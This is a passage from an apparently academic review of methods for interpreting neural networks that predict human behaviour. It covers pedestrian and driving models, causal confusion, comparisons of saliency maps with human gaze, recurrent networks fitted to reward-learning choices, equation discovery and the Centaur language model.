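The interaction score measures accuracy, so a model could respond strongly to neighbours and still score near zero if its responses made predictions worse about as often as they made them better. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) found large responses of this sort in models that predict a car's path. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user that influenced the car. The researchers kept the road users that at least one viewer had marked, 13% on average, and deleted the rest from the input. If the viewers' marks were right, the car would have taken the same path without the deleted road users, so the predictions should have stayed the same.

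In tests by Roelofs and colleagues, deleting road users changed the prediction error by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model. The error changed little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few. In one, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the car made. Roelofs and colleagues averaged the absolute changes, because deleting road users often *improved* the prediction and the gains would have cancelled many of the losses. Comparing average accuracy with and without neighbours can hide such changes. The safest reading of the pedestrian results is therefore that neighbours did not improve the models' predictions, though the models may still have responded to them.

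In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object that some of the deleted road users may have mattered. The viewers did not have to trace indirect effects, such as a slow pedestrian who makes a second pedestrian step into the path of a third. Several people who make no difference individually may also make a difference together. Rahimi and colleagues demonstrated this combined effect by rerunning simulated crowd scenes without certain people. When they removed more than two neighbours who had no effect individually, the simulated pedestrian often took a different path. So if deleting road users changes a prediction in the driving test, the new prediction might sometimes be correct.

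The simulations also allowed a fairer test because the true effect of removing a person could be measured as the average distance between the simulated paths with and without that person. In this test, recent models were already fairly good at ignoring irrelevant neighbours but poor at predicting indirect effects.

Deleting a neighbour shows whether a model depends on them, but not whether it should, which depends on how real people respond to that neighbour. Recordings rarely show this because the same scene never happens again with one person missing. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) still names the lack of true labels as the main obstacle to measuring the influence of surrounding road users, and argues that better attribution methods are needed because attention weights and gradient maps are limited.

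### When a correct Jacobian gives the wrong cause

The network that learned to brake when a dashboard light came on shows *causal confusion*, De Haan and colleagues' term for when an imitating network treats something that accompanies a person's action as its cause. The mistake can be very hard to detect in recorded data. Suppose drivers brake for 20 video frames at a time and the light appears one frame after they press the pedal. A network that copies the light would miss the first frame of braking and brake for one frame too long. With only these two errors each time, its accuracy on held-out recordings would be excellent. But if it controlled the car, it would never brake, because the light comes on only after someone has braked.

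Suppose the network computes the utility of braking, compared with not braking, as −3 + 6 × light, where the light is 1 when on and 0 when off. The predicted probability of braking is then 0.95 with the light on and 0.05 with it off. The Jacobian has a positive entry for the light and zero for everything else, including the pedestrian in the road. This is the wrong explanation of why the *driver* braked. A better explanation method would not correct it, because the Jacobian already describes the network correctly. Retraining might well produce the same result.

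Records of what someone has just done carry the same risk, because people often continue doing it. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. But when the networks drove by themselves, the one that received past positions covered little more than half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. A pedestrian's past path also reflects earlier decisions about where to go, so a model can use it to predict the next step well without representing the person's destination or the obstacle they are avoiding.

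More recordings of the same kind may not correct the mistake, so de Haan and colleagues turn to interventions. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off and tell it which inputs are on. With n inputs, this gives 2^n versions, each relying on a different set of supposed causes. They choose between the versions either by letting them act and keeping those that earn the most reward, or by finding situations in which they disagree and asking the expert what to do. In two simple control tasks, both methods identified the true causes after a few dozen trials or questions, but in the Atari games only the reward method worked.

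These demonstrations were synthetic, and the aim was to build networks that perform well. Someone who wants to explain human drivers has more reason to ask the expert, because high reward shows that a set of inputs is enough for good driving, but people may use other information. If someone turned on the dashboard light while a person was driving and the person did not brake, that would be evidence about what information the person uses.

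### Comparing maps with human vision

Other studies link networks with people by checking whether a network's map highlights what people look at or find informative. Most of these networks were trained to label photographs or win games, not to predict human behaviour. The studies are still relevant because researchers could easily use the same comparison to support a map from a behavioural model.

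*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) has the largest set of human data, with 79 experiments and 7,810 participants, but it covers only 25 photographs. Participants rated how informative small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, or reproduced a dot's position from memory. The researchers added eye-tracking data from three earlier viewing tasks. They turned each of these six measures into a map of every photograph, then used a standard statistical method to extract a shared map, which accounted for 53% of the variation in the human data.

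The best match, a correlation of 0.71, came from AlexNet, an early and fairly simple image classifier. The map was made with guided backpropagation averaged over noisy copies of the photograph. The averages by type of map were:

| Type of map | Average correlation with the shared human map |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation and variants | 0.51 |
| Attention built into the network | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM and related methods | 0.27 |

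This ranking is evidence against treating human-like maps as faithful. Guided backpropagation gave the most human-like maps, but its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights, a test that Grad-CAM passed. Built-in attention weights, which the network uses in its calculation, matched people less well.

Agreement with people depended more on the map method, which explained 35.9% of the variation, than on the network's architecture (25.3%) or its training images (1.5%). Langlois and colleagues report that two older programs predicted the human maps about as well as the networks did. These programs detect features such as contrast and enclosed shapes and contain no trained classifier, so a map can resemble human vision without explaining any network's decision.

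The researchers then tested whether the highlighted regions were useful. They flashed photographs for a fifth of a second with only half of the area visible. People recognised the contents better when the network's map of that photograph determined the visible half than when the map of another photograph did, and they did best with the guided backpropagation maps. In the reverse test, networks classified photographs better when the matching human map determined what they could see. These interventions show that the regions contain information both people and networks can use, but they don't establish that the network relied on those regions when it saw the whole photograph. For example, a person may recognise a dog from its ears even if the network had recognised it from the grass.

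### Using behaviour to choose an explanation method

In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) compare explanations by their effect on behaviour instead of their appearance. They keep only the pixels that a map ranks highest and check which of the resulting images people or networks can still recognise. A good map should preserve which images are easy and which are difficult, as well as keeping accuracy high. When people saw objects cut out from their backgrounds, they identified 93% correctly, but the images they found difficult were often not the ones they had found difficult in the original set (the correlation was 0.38).

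The researchers first tried the method on pairs of networks, where they could compare the maps directly. Across 11 networks and 12 explanation methods, the maps differed much more between methods than between retrained copies of a network. For most networks, methods that gave similar maps for a pair also gave similar patterns of success on the masked images, with a correlation of 0.70 for the widely used ResNet-50. The best method on average took gradients over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, and the worst was an older method called deconvolution. The gap between them was small, with average behavioural correlations of 0.73 and 0.66.

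In the human experiment, 56 people viewed masked versions of 40 images. With the best method, they were right 84% of the time when only 5% of the pixels were visible. The method was also compared with Bubbles, an established technique that finds informative regions by showing people random patches. The pattern of easy and difficult images was somewhat closer to the original than with Bubbles, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). Even matching Bubbles would be useful, because Bubbles needed about 36,000 trials for the same 40 images.

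The evidence that the top-ranked method explains human behaviour better than the bottom-ranked one is weaker than it appears. Muzellec and colleagues report p = 0.009, but their test statistic, t = 1.888 with five degrees of freedom, gives a p-value of about 0.06 one-sided or 0.12 two-sided. The evidence was clearer in the same comparison with two macaques (p = 0.019).

MAPS judges its behavioural test by how similar two networks' maps are, not by how faithfully either map describes its network. A method that only outlined the main object would give similar maps for any two networks, and both networks might recognise the outlined objects equally well. MAPS can therefore help researchers find regions that people use to recognise objects, but they would need a separate test to find out whether the network normally relies on those regions.

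### What agreement with gaze can show

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared the attention of networks that play Atari games with the gaze of expert players. To map a network's attention, they blurred one small area of the screen at a time and measured the change in the network's internal state just before its final softmax. These maps have a better claim to faithfulness than most because they come from an intervention. The human maps came from a second network that predicts where experts look, and they had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze.

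The playing networks' maps had a correlation of 0.17 with the human maps before training and 0.32 after it. Even an untrained network responds to conspicuous parts of the picture, which also attract people's gaze, so any comparison with gaze needs an untrained network as a control.

The increase during training is more informative, because agreement with gaze rose along with the game score. This suggests that the networks were learning to respond to objects that also matter to people. But a network can respond to the same objects as a person and use them differently. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like than usual just before the network lost a life. In one case, the network responded to Pac-Man and the approaching ghost, as a person would, but still ran into the ghost.

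Gaze also doesn't record everything people take into account. Players can remember how many lives they have left without looking at the counter, so a network that responds to the counter will seem less human-like than it is. Guo and colleagues therefore added a measure that penalises a network only for missing areas that people look at. The opposite error is also possible, because people look at many things that don't affect what they do next.

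Judging a map by its agreement with gaze can hide a fault like the braking network's. That network has learned the wrong cue, so a faithful map would disagree with the driver's gaze and reveal the fault. But if researchers tried several explanation methods and kept the one closest to the driver's gaze, they might choose a map that highlights the pedestrian and miss the fault.

It is therefore better to test first whether the map is faithful to the network, by changing the inputs it highlights and checking whether the network's output changes. If the map passes, comparing it with gaze can help show whether the network and the person use similar information. Without that test, a mismatch could mean that the map is wrong, that the network differs from people, or that the gaze data don't capture everything the person used. A match could mean only that the map and the person's gaze both fall on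 the same conspicuous objects.

Comparisons with gaze can still be a good source of hypotheses. Guo and colleagues recommend using them to find scenes in which a network and a person seem to differ, then changing those scenes to find out why. A plausible map may also help a passenger follow what a car is doing, as long as nobody presents it as proof of how the car decides.

Testing a claim about human drivers requires an experiment on them. Researchers could use a simulator to remove the pedestrian or turn on the dashboard light, show the same altered scenes to people and the network, and compare how their braking changes.

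## Recurrent networks fitted to people's choices

Reward-learning tasks have far fewer inputs than traffic. In the snack task, a recurrent network receives only the last button press and whether it earned a snack, so researchers can feed it any history and see what it predicts. The difficulty is that a reward can affect choices many trials later, but the network receives it as input only once. After that, the reward can affect predictions only through the network's internal state.

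### How an old reward reaches the next choice

Let h(t) be the state just before choice t, a list with one number per unit. The network computes it from the previous state, the last press a(t−1) and the last reward r(t−1), using the same function f on every trial:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), a(t−1), r(t−1))

P(t) = softmax of the utilities computed from h(t)

A reward from k trials ago enters the state once and then passes through f another k − 1 times. By the chain rule, its influence is the product of all the steps:

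dP(t)/dr(t−k) = dP(t)/dh(t) × J(t) × J(t−1) × … × J(t−k+2) × dh(t−k+1)/dr(t−k)

Here J(i) is the Jacobian of a single step, the matrix of derivatives of h(i) with respect to h(i−1). For the latest reward, k is 1 and the product contains no Jacobians.

Q-learning is simple enough to work out by hand. It keeps one value, Q, for each button. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of the pressed button moves 30% of the way towards the reward:

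new Q = Q + 0.3 × (reward − Q) = 0.7 × Q + 0.3 × reward

The derivative is 0.3 with respect to the reward and 0.7 with respect to the old value. If someone keeps pressing the same button, past rewards have these influences on its value:

| Reward from | Calculation | Influence on the value |
|---|---|---|
| The last trial | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Two trials ago | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Three trials ago | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.147 |
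| k trials ago | 0.3 × 0.7^(k−1) | |

Over a long history these influences add up to one, so the value is a weighted average of past rewards. Their influence on the choice also depends on the softmax. If the model doubles the values before applying softmax and both buttons are equally likely, the slope of the choice probability with respect to the value is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the last two rewards have influences of 0.15 and 0.105 on the probability.

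The factors depend on what happened in between. Simple Q-learning doesn't change a button's value when the person presses the other one, so the factor for that trial is 1 instead of 0.7. In a recurrent network, the factors can depend on the whole state, so the effect of the same reward may fade quickly in one history and slowly in another.

The derivative also holds every later press and reward at its recorded value. In a real session, an extra snack might lead someone to keep pressing the left button, which would change the rewards that followed. To include such effects, researchers have to let the network make its own choices in the task.

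*Integrated accounts of behavioral and neuroimaging data* (Dezfouli, Morris and colleagues, 2018) fits a recurrent network to choices and brain scans. A poster by Dezfouli and colleagues on this work plots the derivative of choice with respect to reward.

### What fixed points reveal about memory

A long product of different Jacobians is hard to interpret. Researchers often simplify it by repeating one input, such as an unrewarded left press, until the network reaches a state that stops changing, called a *fixed point* for that input. In Q-learning, repeated unrewarded presses of a button take its value to 0, and repeated rewarded presses take it to 1.

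Near a fixed point, every step has almost the same Jacobian, J. If something disturbs the state slightly, the disturbance after n more trials is about J^n times the original one. In certain directions, called eigenvectors, J only multiplies the disturbance by a number, its *eigenvalue* λ. After n trials the disturbance is λ^n times its original size, so it halves in

ln 0.5 / ln |λ| trials

A disturbance to the network's state shrinks by half in 1.9 trials if its eigenvalue is 0.7, and in 13.5 trials if it is 0.95. With an eigenvalue of 1, the disturbance doesn't fade, and with one above 1, it grows until the state leaves the neighbourhood of the fixed point. With an eigenvalue of −0.7, the disturbance changes sign on every trial as it shrinks, which could make someone alternate between buttons.

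Eigenvalues are easier to compare across training runs than individual weights. Retraining may swap the units or change their scale, which alters the entries of the Jacobian J but not its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues can still differ between runs if the networks have learned different functions.

The Jacobian's eigenvalues describe how fast an influence eventually fades, but not when it is largest. Suppose a network has two units that each keep 0.7 of their value from trial to trial. A reward adds 0.3 to the first unit, the second unit also gains half of the first unit's old value, and only the second unit affects the choice. Both eigenvalues are 0.7, but the last reward has no influence on the second unit, and the rewards from two, three, four and five trials ago have influences of 0.15, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.21. The product of Jacobians shows this delay.

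A fixed point may also lie far from anything in the data. The better button in the snack task gave a reward at most a quarter of the time, so at most about one in a thousand runs of five presses on it would be rewarded every time. The state a network reaches after endless rewards is therefore largely an extrapolation.

### Rewards that are either zero or one

The reward in the snack task is a yes-or-no input, so the derivative of the network's output with respect to reward describes a small change that never occurs in the task. This derivative can even have the opposite sign from the actual effect of going from no reward to a reward.

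Suppose a reward of size r changes the utility of repeating a press by −0.5 × r in one network and by −0.5 × r + 2 × r × (1 − r) in another. On every possible trial r is either 0 or 1, which makes the extra term zero, so the two networks make identical predictions. But after an unrewarded press, the slope with respect to r is −0.5 in the first network and +1.5 in the second. Someone who relied on the second slope would conclude that snacks encourage people to repeat a press, although both networks predict the opposite.

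Running each network with a reward of 0 and again with a reward of 1 gives a difference of −0.5 for both. The same comparison works for a reward from an earlier trial if the analyst reruns all the trials after it.

### Feeding a network chosen histories

Dezfouli and colleagues made this kind of comparison on the snack task. They trained separate networks for each of three groups, 34 healthy controls, 34 people with depression and 33 with bipolar disorder, and tested each network on people left out of its training. The strongest of four simpler models was a logistic regression on past presses and rewards. The networks' average penalty was lower than the regression's by 0.069 for healthy participants, 0.107 for those with depression and 0.128 for those with bipolar disorder. The networks therefore typically gave the button people pressed a probability about 7%, 11% and 14% higher than the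 regression did.

The researchers could not identify the network's mechanism by inspecting it, so they ran controlled experiments on it. In one set, they gave it ten right presses followed by twenty left presses and varied only which presses earned a snack. The predicted probability of repeating a press fell after each reward, but it fell less if the same button had already earned several rewards.

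This explains how people could favour the better button even though a reward made them more likely to leave it. The better button paid more often, so its rewards triggered less switching. Dezfouli and colleagues then checked the pattern in the original data. In all three groups, people were more likely to stay after a reward if the button had already paid more than twice than if it had not paid before. A Jacobian for a single history would have shown the dip, but at least two histories are needed to see that earlier rewards make it smaller.

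The first experiments missed the switching back and forth that many patients showed in the data. Runs of a single press made up about 37% of all runs in the depression group and 45% in the bipolar group, compared with 17% among healthy participants. The histories in those experiments contained a run of ten right presses before the switch, so nothing in them would have set off rapid alternation. The researchers therefore designed a new history of six right presses followed by left, right, left, and then let each network continue with its most probable choice. The two networks fitted to patients kept alternating, while the one fitted to healthy participants settled on a button.

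Probing with histories therefore requires someone to think of the right history. Dezfouli and colleagues would like to automate the search, but they warn that no person might ever produce the sequences that best separate the groups. The richer description also barely improved diagnosis. Choosing the group whose network best predicted a person's presses gave the right label 52% of the time, compared with 50% for their generalised version of Q-learning. The result was clearly better than chance only for healthy participants.

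A network trained on a whole group may also have a longer memory than anyone in the group. For example, half of the participants might nearly always repeat a rewarded press and the other half nearly always switch after one, with nobody's choices depending on anything before the last trial. To predict well, the network has to infer which kind of participant made the choices, so the first few trials will influence its predictions for the rest of the session. Its eigenvalues could then be close to 1 even though every participant's memory lasts one trial. Dezfouli and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

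### Networks small enough to plot

Fitting a separate network to each individual avoids pooling data from different people. Ji-An and colleagues did this in six reward-learning tasks, three with animals and three with people, and kept the networks small enough to plot. They compared these networks with more than 30 classical models in the animal tasks and more than ten in the human tasks.

Networks with two units gave the best or nearly the best predictions of monkeys' and rats' choices, and networks with four units predicted best for mice in a harder task. At every size tested, the networks predicted better than classical models that tracked the same number of quantities. The human tasks had more options and needed 5 to 20 units, although networks with two to four units still predicted better than classical models of the same size.

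People completed only 150 to 200 trials each, too few to train a network from scratch. The researchers first trained a large "teacher" network on everyone, then trained a small "student" network to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for one person. For a typical mouse, this reduced the trials needed to beat the best classical model from 3,000 to 350. Because the teacher learned from everyone, a student network may partly describe the group.

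With a single unit and two options, the logit L, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first option, describes the whole state. Ji-An and colleagues plotted how much L changes on each trial against its current level, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and reward. For a learner that moves 30% of the way towards a target preference L*, the curve is a straight line:

change in L = 0.3 × (L* − L)

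The line crosses zero at the fixed point L*, and its slope is −0.3. Adding 1 to the slope gives the Jacobian of one step, 0.7. The plot, called a *phase portrait*, shows the Jacobian at every level of preference instead of at one point. A curved line means the learning rate depends on how strong the preference already is.

The method worked well for two monkeys choosing between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, with the rates swapping without warning. In Q-learning, repeated unrewarded choices lead to indifference. A Bayesian model that infers which option is currently better treats an unrewarded choice as evidence for the other option, so it moves towards a firm preference. The network fitted to one monkey moved towards indifference, as in Q-learning. But its curves were bent, and rewards pushed it further towards one option than the other, which none of the classical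 models had predicted.

The two-unit networks suggested a new rule for forgetting. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option rather than towards zero. When the researchers added this rule to Q-learning, the model predicted choices better than versions with ordinary forgetting and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This improvement is stronger evidence for the rule than the plot alone. However, all the data came from earlier studies, so an experiment designed to provoke the drift would be a better test.

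In another task, each choice usually led to one of two states but sometimes to the other, and the state determined the chance of a reward. A reward after an unusual transition made several rats and mice nearly indifferent between the options. Animals that showed this pattern more strongly also performed better (correlation 0.62).

Phase portraits are hard to draw for networks with more than two units, so for the human tasks Ji-An and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the change in each preference from the current preferences. Its coefficients resemble a single Jacobian averaged over the whole session. The coefficients showed, for example, that a reward for one of four options sometimes lowered the values of the others. But averaging loses the curvature that made the one-unit plots informative.

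### Replacing a formula one part at a time

Eckstein and colleagues kept the structure of a learning formula but replaced its parts with networks. Their 862 participants made 617,871 valid choices among four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, with payoffs that drifted over time. Because rewards could take many values, derivatives with respect to reward are easier to justify here than in the snack task.

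The starting point was the best of 48 versions of Q-learning. It has a reward part, which updates the values, and a habit part, which adds a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. The researchers relaxed the restrictions in stages and tested every model on the same 86 people, whose choices they had kept out of training:

| Model | What the networks replace or add | Choices predicted correctly |
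|---|---|---|
| Best Q-learning formula | Nothing | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | The rules for updating values and habits | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The update can also depend on the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | Each part gets its own memory, separate from the values | 68.3% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | Everything | 68.3% |

The small gain from RL-ANN is the most informative result. RL-ANN could learn any rule that combines a reward with the option's old value, yet it barely improved on the formula. Q-learning's weakness in this task therefore seems to come from what it stores rather than the form of its update rule. Eckstein and colleagues claim that no change to the update rule could improve prediction. That is slightly too strong because it assumes that training found the best rule, but the gap of more than seven points to the last two models makes it unlikely that training missed a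 large improvement.

Memory-ANN closed that gap while remaining more restricted than an ordinary recurrent network. It still processes rewards and past choices in separate parts, applies the same rule to every option, and adds the results. Its memory affects choices indirectly, by changing how many points count as a good reward and how much a difference in points matters. When the researchers gave the model the same new reward after different reward histories, it assigned the option very different values. The effect took up to several dozen trials to disappear.

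Suppose someone has chosen the same option twice and just received 60 points. With a learning rate of 0.3, the last two rewards add 0.3 × 60 + 0.21 × 80 = 34.8 to the option's value if the earlier reward was 80, but only 26.4 if it was 40. Q-learning is therefore more likely to repeat the choice when the rewards have fallen than when they have risen. People did the opposite, as if they expected the trend to continue. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN reproduced this pattern, but RL-ANN did not.

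A Jacobian through time could reveal the negative influence of the earlier reward. The series of hybrid models helps explain this influence, because it appeared only when the update had access to more than the reward and the chosen option's old value. The main component of the memory also predicted how quickly people responded, although the researchers had not used response times in training. This is independent evidence that the memory describes something about the participants.

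The shape of an individual part is less certain. The learned relation between reward and value was nearly a straight line in RL-ANN, but in Memory-ANN, fitted to the same choices, it was S-shaped and did not depend on the old value at all. Because the curve depends on the rest of the model, a plot of it describes how people respond to rewards only if the rest of the model is right. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted a single model to all participants. Their analyses of changes within individuals suggest that the model's memory does more than distinguish between types of participant, but they do not rule out that such differences contribute.

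### Limiting memory and searching for formulas

With a hybrid model, researchers must decide in advance which parts to separate. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) determine more of that separation through training. They penalise a recurrent network for carrying excess information from one step to the next. A quantity stays in the network's state only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, so the trained network tends to keep a few separate quantities that a person can examine. When they fitted the network to rats' choices, they obtained simple models with testable predictions about the brain.

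If the penalty is too weak, the state remains cluttered, and if it is too strong, the network may drop a memory that has a small but real effect on choices. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* applies the method to a more complex human task with hidden structure, which is a harder test than choosing between two levers.

Other researchers search directly for a formula or a short program. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapts FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an evolutionary search keeps improving the most successful ones. The resulting programs predicted choices better than the best handmade models in data from three species. The language model writes the behavioural model but does not itself predict people's choices.

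SPICE, the method in *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*, fits recurrent networks and then searches for short equations that describe them. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) also searched for equations, and concluded that people's learning from rewards is nonlinear.

An analyst can do more with a formula than with a table of slopes, such as working out its Jacobian for any history, changing one term to see the effect, or giving it to another laboratory to test. An automated search also reduces the labour of interpreting a flexible model, which *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes as substantial. But the search has its own biases. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) points out that language models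 bring biases from their training data, while methods that assemble equations can express only a limited range of mechanisms.

### Recovering strategies from simulated learners

All these methods can produce a neat account of behaviour, so researchers test them on simulated learners whose rules they know. Ji-An and colleagues generated choices from Q-learning and Bayesian models. Their tiny networks predicted these choices as well as the true models did, and the number of units in the best network matched the number of changing quantities in the true model. Miller and colleagues used their penalised networks to recover the form of known models. Eckstein and colleagues could usually tell which of their models had generated a set of choices, and recovered the main features of Memory-ANN's memory from artificial data.

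These tests show that a method can find a strategy if the network can represent it. In *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) studied how mice learn a new task over several weeks, using a network that predicts how each trial changes the weight a mouse gives to what it sees. With simulated mice that learned only from the current trial, the network recovered the correct rule more accurately as the amount of data grew. When the simulated rule also depended on earlier rewards, a recurrent version of the network detected this dependence, but a version without memory could not represent it and so missed it.

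For real mice, the recurrent version predicted best. Its fit suggested that learning depends on several past trials, and that after a mistake, mice tended to change their behaviour in a way that made them less accurate. When Liu and colleagues retrained the networks from different starting points, the predictions stayed similar and the inferred rules varied modestly. The main features of the rules were the same each time, which makes them more credible than the exact curves.

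Even a method that perfectly recovers strategies in simulations can't distinguish those that always lead to the same choices. For example, one program could store a single value for a button and update it with a learning rate of 0.3. Another could store every past reward from the button and average them with weights of 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on. Even their derivatives with respect to past rewards are identical, but the programs are very different accounts of memory. *Toward an automated science of the mind* identifies this as a central problem for automated search and suggests adding restrictions to reduce it.

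Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, use a language model to guide a search for cognitive models written as programs. One component of the search rejects programs with an invalid structure, and another removes redundant parameters. Across three tasks, the resulting models predicted behaviour about as well as models designed for each task. When the researchers left out one of the components, the discovered models violated constraints on behaviour more often, and their parameters were less consistently linked to other measures of people's cognition. Such measures can help researchers choose between programs that fit the recorded choices equally well. Brain recordings or response times could also help, if the programs make different predictions about them.

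## Looking inside large models used to simulate people

Kwon and colleagues used a language model to write behavioural models, but other researchers use the language model itself as the behavioural model. A language model is a transformer trained to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If the text describes an experiment and a participant's choices so far, the model's probabilities for the next token predict the participant's next choice. Some researchers prompt an existing model with such a description, while others train it further on records of real choices.

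### Centaur

The main example of further training is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They turned 160 psychology experiments into a text dataset called Psych-101, with one document for each participant's whole session. It contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They kept Llama's 70 billion parameters fixed and added small tables of trainable parameters to its layers, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They calculated the training loss only on the tokens that recorded a human response.

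On participants kept out of training, the average penalty was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for particular tasks. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the response the person gave. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on tasks that were missing from its training data:

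| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that each had one set of parameters for all participants, whereas researchers normally fit such models to individuals. Centaur receives all of a person's earlier choices as input, so it can adapt its predictions to that kind of participant, much as a small recurrent network trained on a whole group can.

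### Human answers or human thinking?

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than producing a whole session of humanlike choices. Suppose one option gives a reward 80% of the time and another 20%, and these rates swap after 50 trials. A model that repeats the person's last choice will predict most of their choices correctly, but it will not adapt to the swap if it plays by itself.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on this task, using a simulated learner in place of a person. Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did. But when the models made all the choices themselves, Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option throughout. Llama's choices looked more like the learner's. In a second task, people explore more when they have six free choices than when they have one, and Centaur did not reproduce this difference. Binz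 and colleagues had run Centaur on the same task and found that it earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Centaur could match people's average points even if its choices did not depend on how many trials remained, but the two studies seem to disagree about exploration.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, a 2025 paper from Zhejiang University, tested whether Centaur needs the task instructions. On four tasks where Centaur predicts behaviour especially well, it still beat the cognitive models when the researchers deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". On two of the tasks, it beat them even when the text contained only the earlier choices. The paper concludes that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

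These results show that a good fit is not evidence that a model understands the task. Centaur's predictions were better with the original text in every comparison, so the results do not show that it ignores the instructions when it has them. The instruction to answer "J" is also a doubtful test, because the participant's earlier choices plainly did not follow it, and a model trained to predict that participant should disregard it.

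Other critics point to human limits that Centaur lacks. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) reports that simple changes to an experiment produce wildly implausible behaviour. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and could be prompted to give reaction times of 1 millisecond.

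Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition has to rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, but Centaur could probably learn to predict data with that pattern. They call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. They also note that many participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly, while Centaur received a written description, and that nobody had given people the written version for comparison.

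Centaur can still help researchers find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, ranked by reliability, had recommended each one. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people count recommendations and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer recommendations because a more reliable expert favoured it.

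The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores. The first score gives every expert a weight of 1, and the second gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable. A product recommended only by the best expert scores 1 on both. A product recommended only by the two least reliable experts scores 2 on the first and 0.375 on the second, so which product ranks higher depends on how the scores are weighted. The researchers compared the formulas using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better. The AIC fell from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. The new formula can be tested on people without assuming that Centaur thinks as they do.

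### Why gradients and attention maps reveal less here

Binz and colleagues suggest using attention maps, among other tools, to look inside Centaur and generate hypotheses about how people process information. Both attention maps and input gradients are harder to interpret in Centaur than in a travel model. A travel model has an input for cost, so its derivative with respect to cost is an effect per dollar. A language model replaces each token with a list of thousands of numbers, none of which stands for a reward or a price. A word such as "left" also can't be increased by a small amount, as a cost can.

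Information from different words also mixes in the early layers, as it did in the recurrent text classifiers, so a large attention weight on "points" in a later layer may reflect the button press mentioned just before it. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so a single prediction produces 5,120 attention maps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats saliency and attention maps as useful clues, but requires interventions on a model's internal variables before calling an explanation mechanistic.

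To test whether Centaur's prediction depends on a particular part of the text, an analyst can avoid these difficulties by editing that part and running the model again. For example, changing "You get 7 points" to "You get 70 points" shows how that reward affects the next prediction.

### Jacobian Scopes

When a session contains thousands of tokens, trying every edit is slow. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use derivatives to find the influential tokens in one backward sweep. Let x(t) be the list of numbers for token t, and y the final list from which the model computes its logits. The method takes three steps:

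1. Take the Jacobian J(t) = dy/dx(t), which describes how a small change to the token's list changes y.
2. Choose a direction v in y that represents the property to explain.
3. Calculate the influence of the token as the length of the list v · J(t).

For example, if v · J(t) is (0.3, −0.4), the influence score is the length of that vector, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. A length is never negative, so the score cannot show whether a token made an answer more or less likely.

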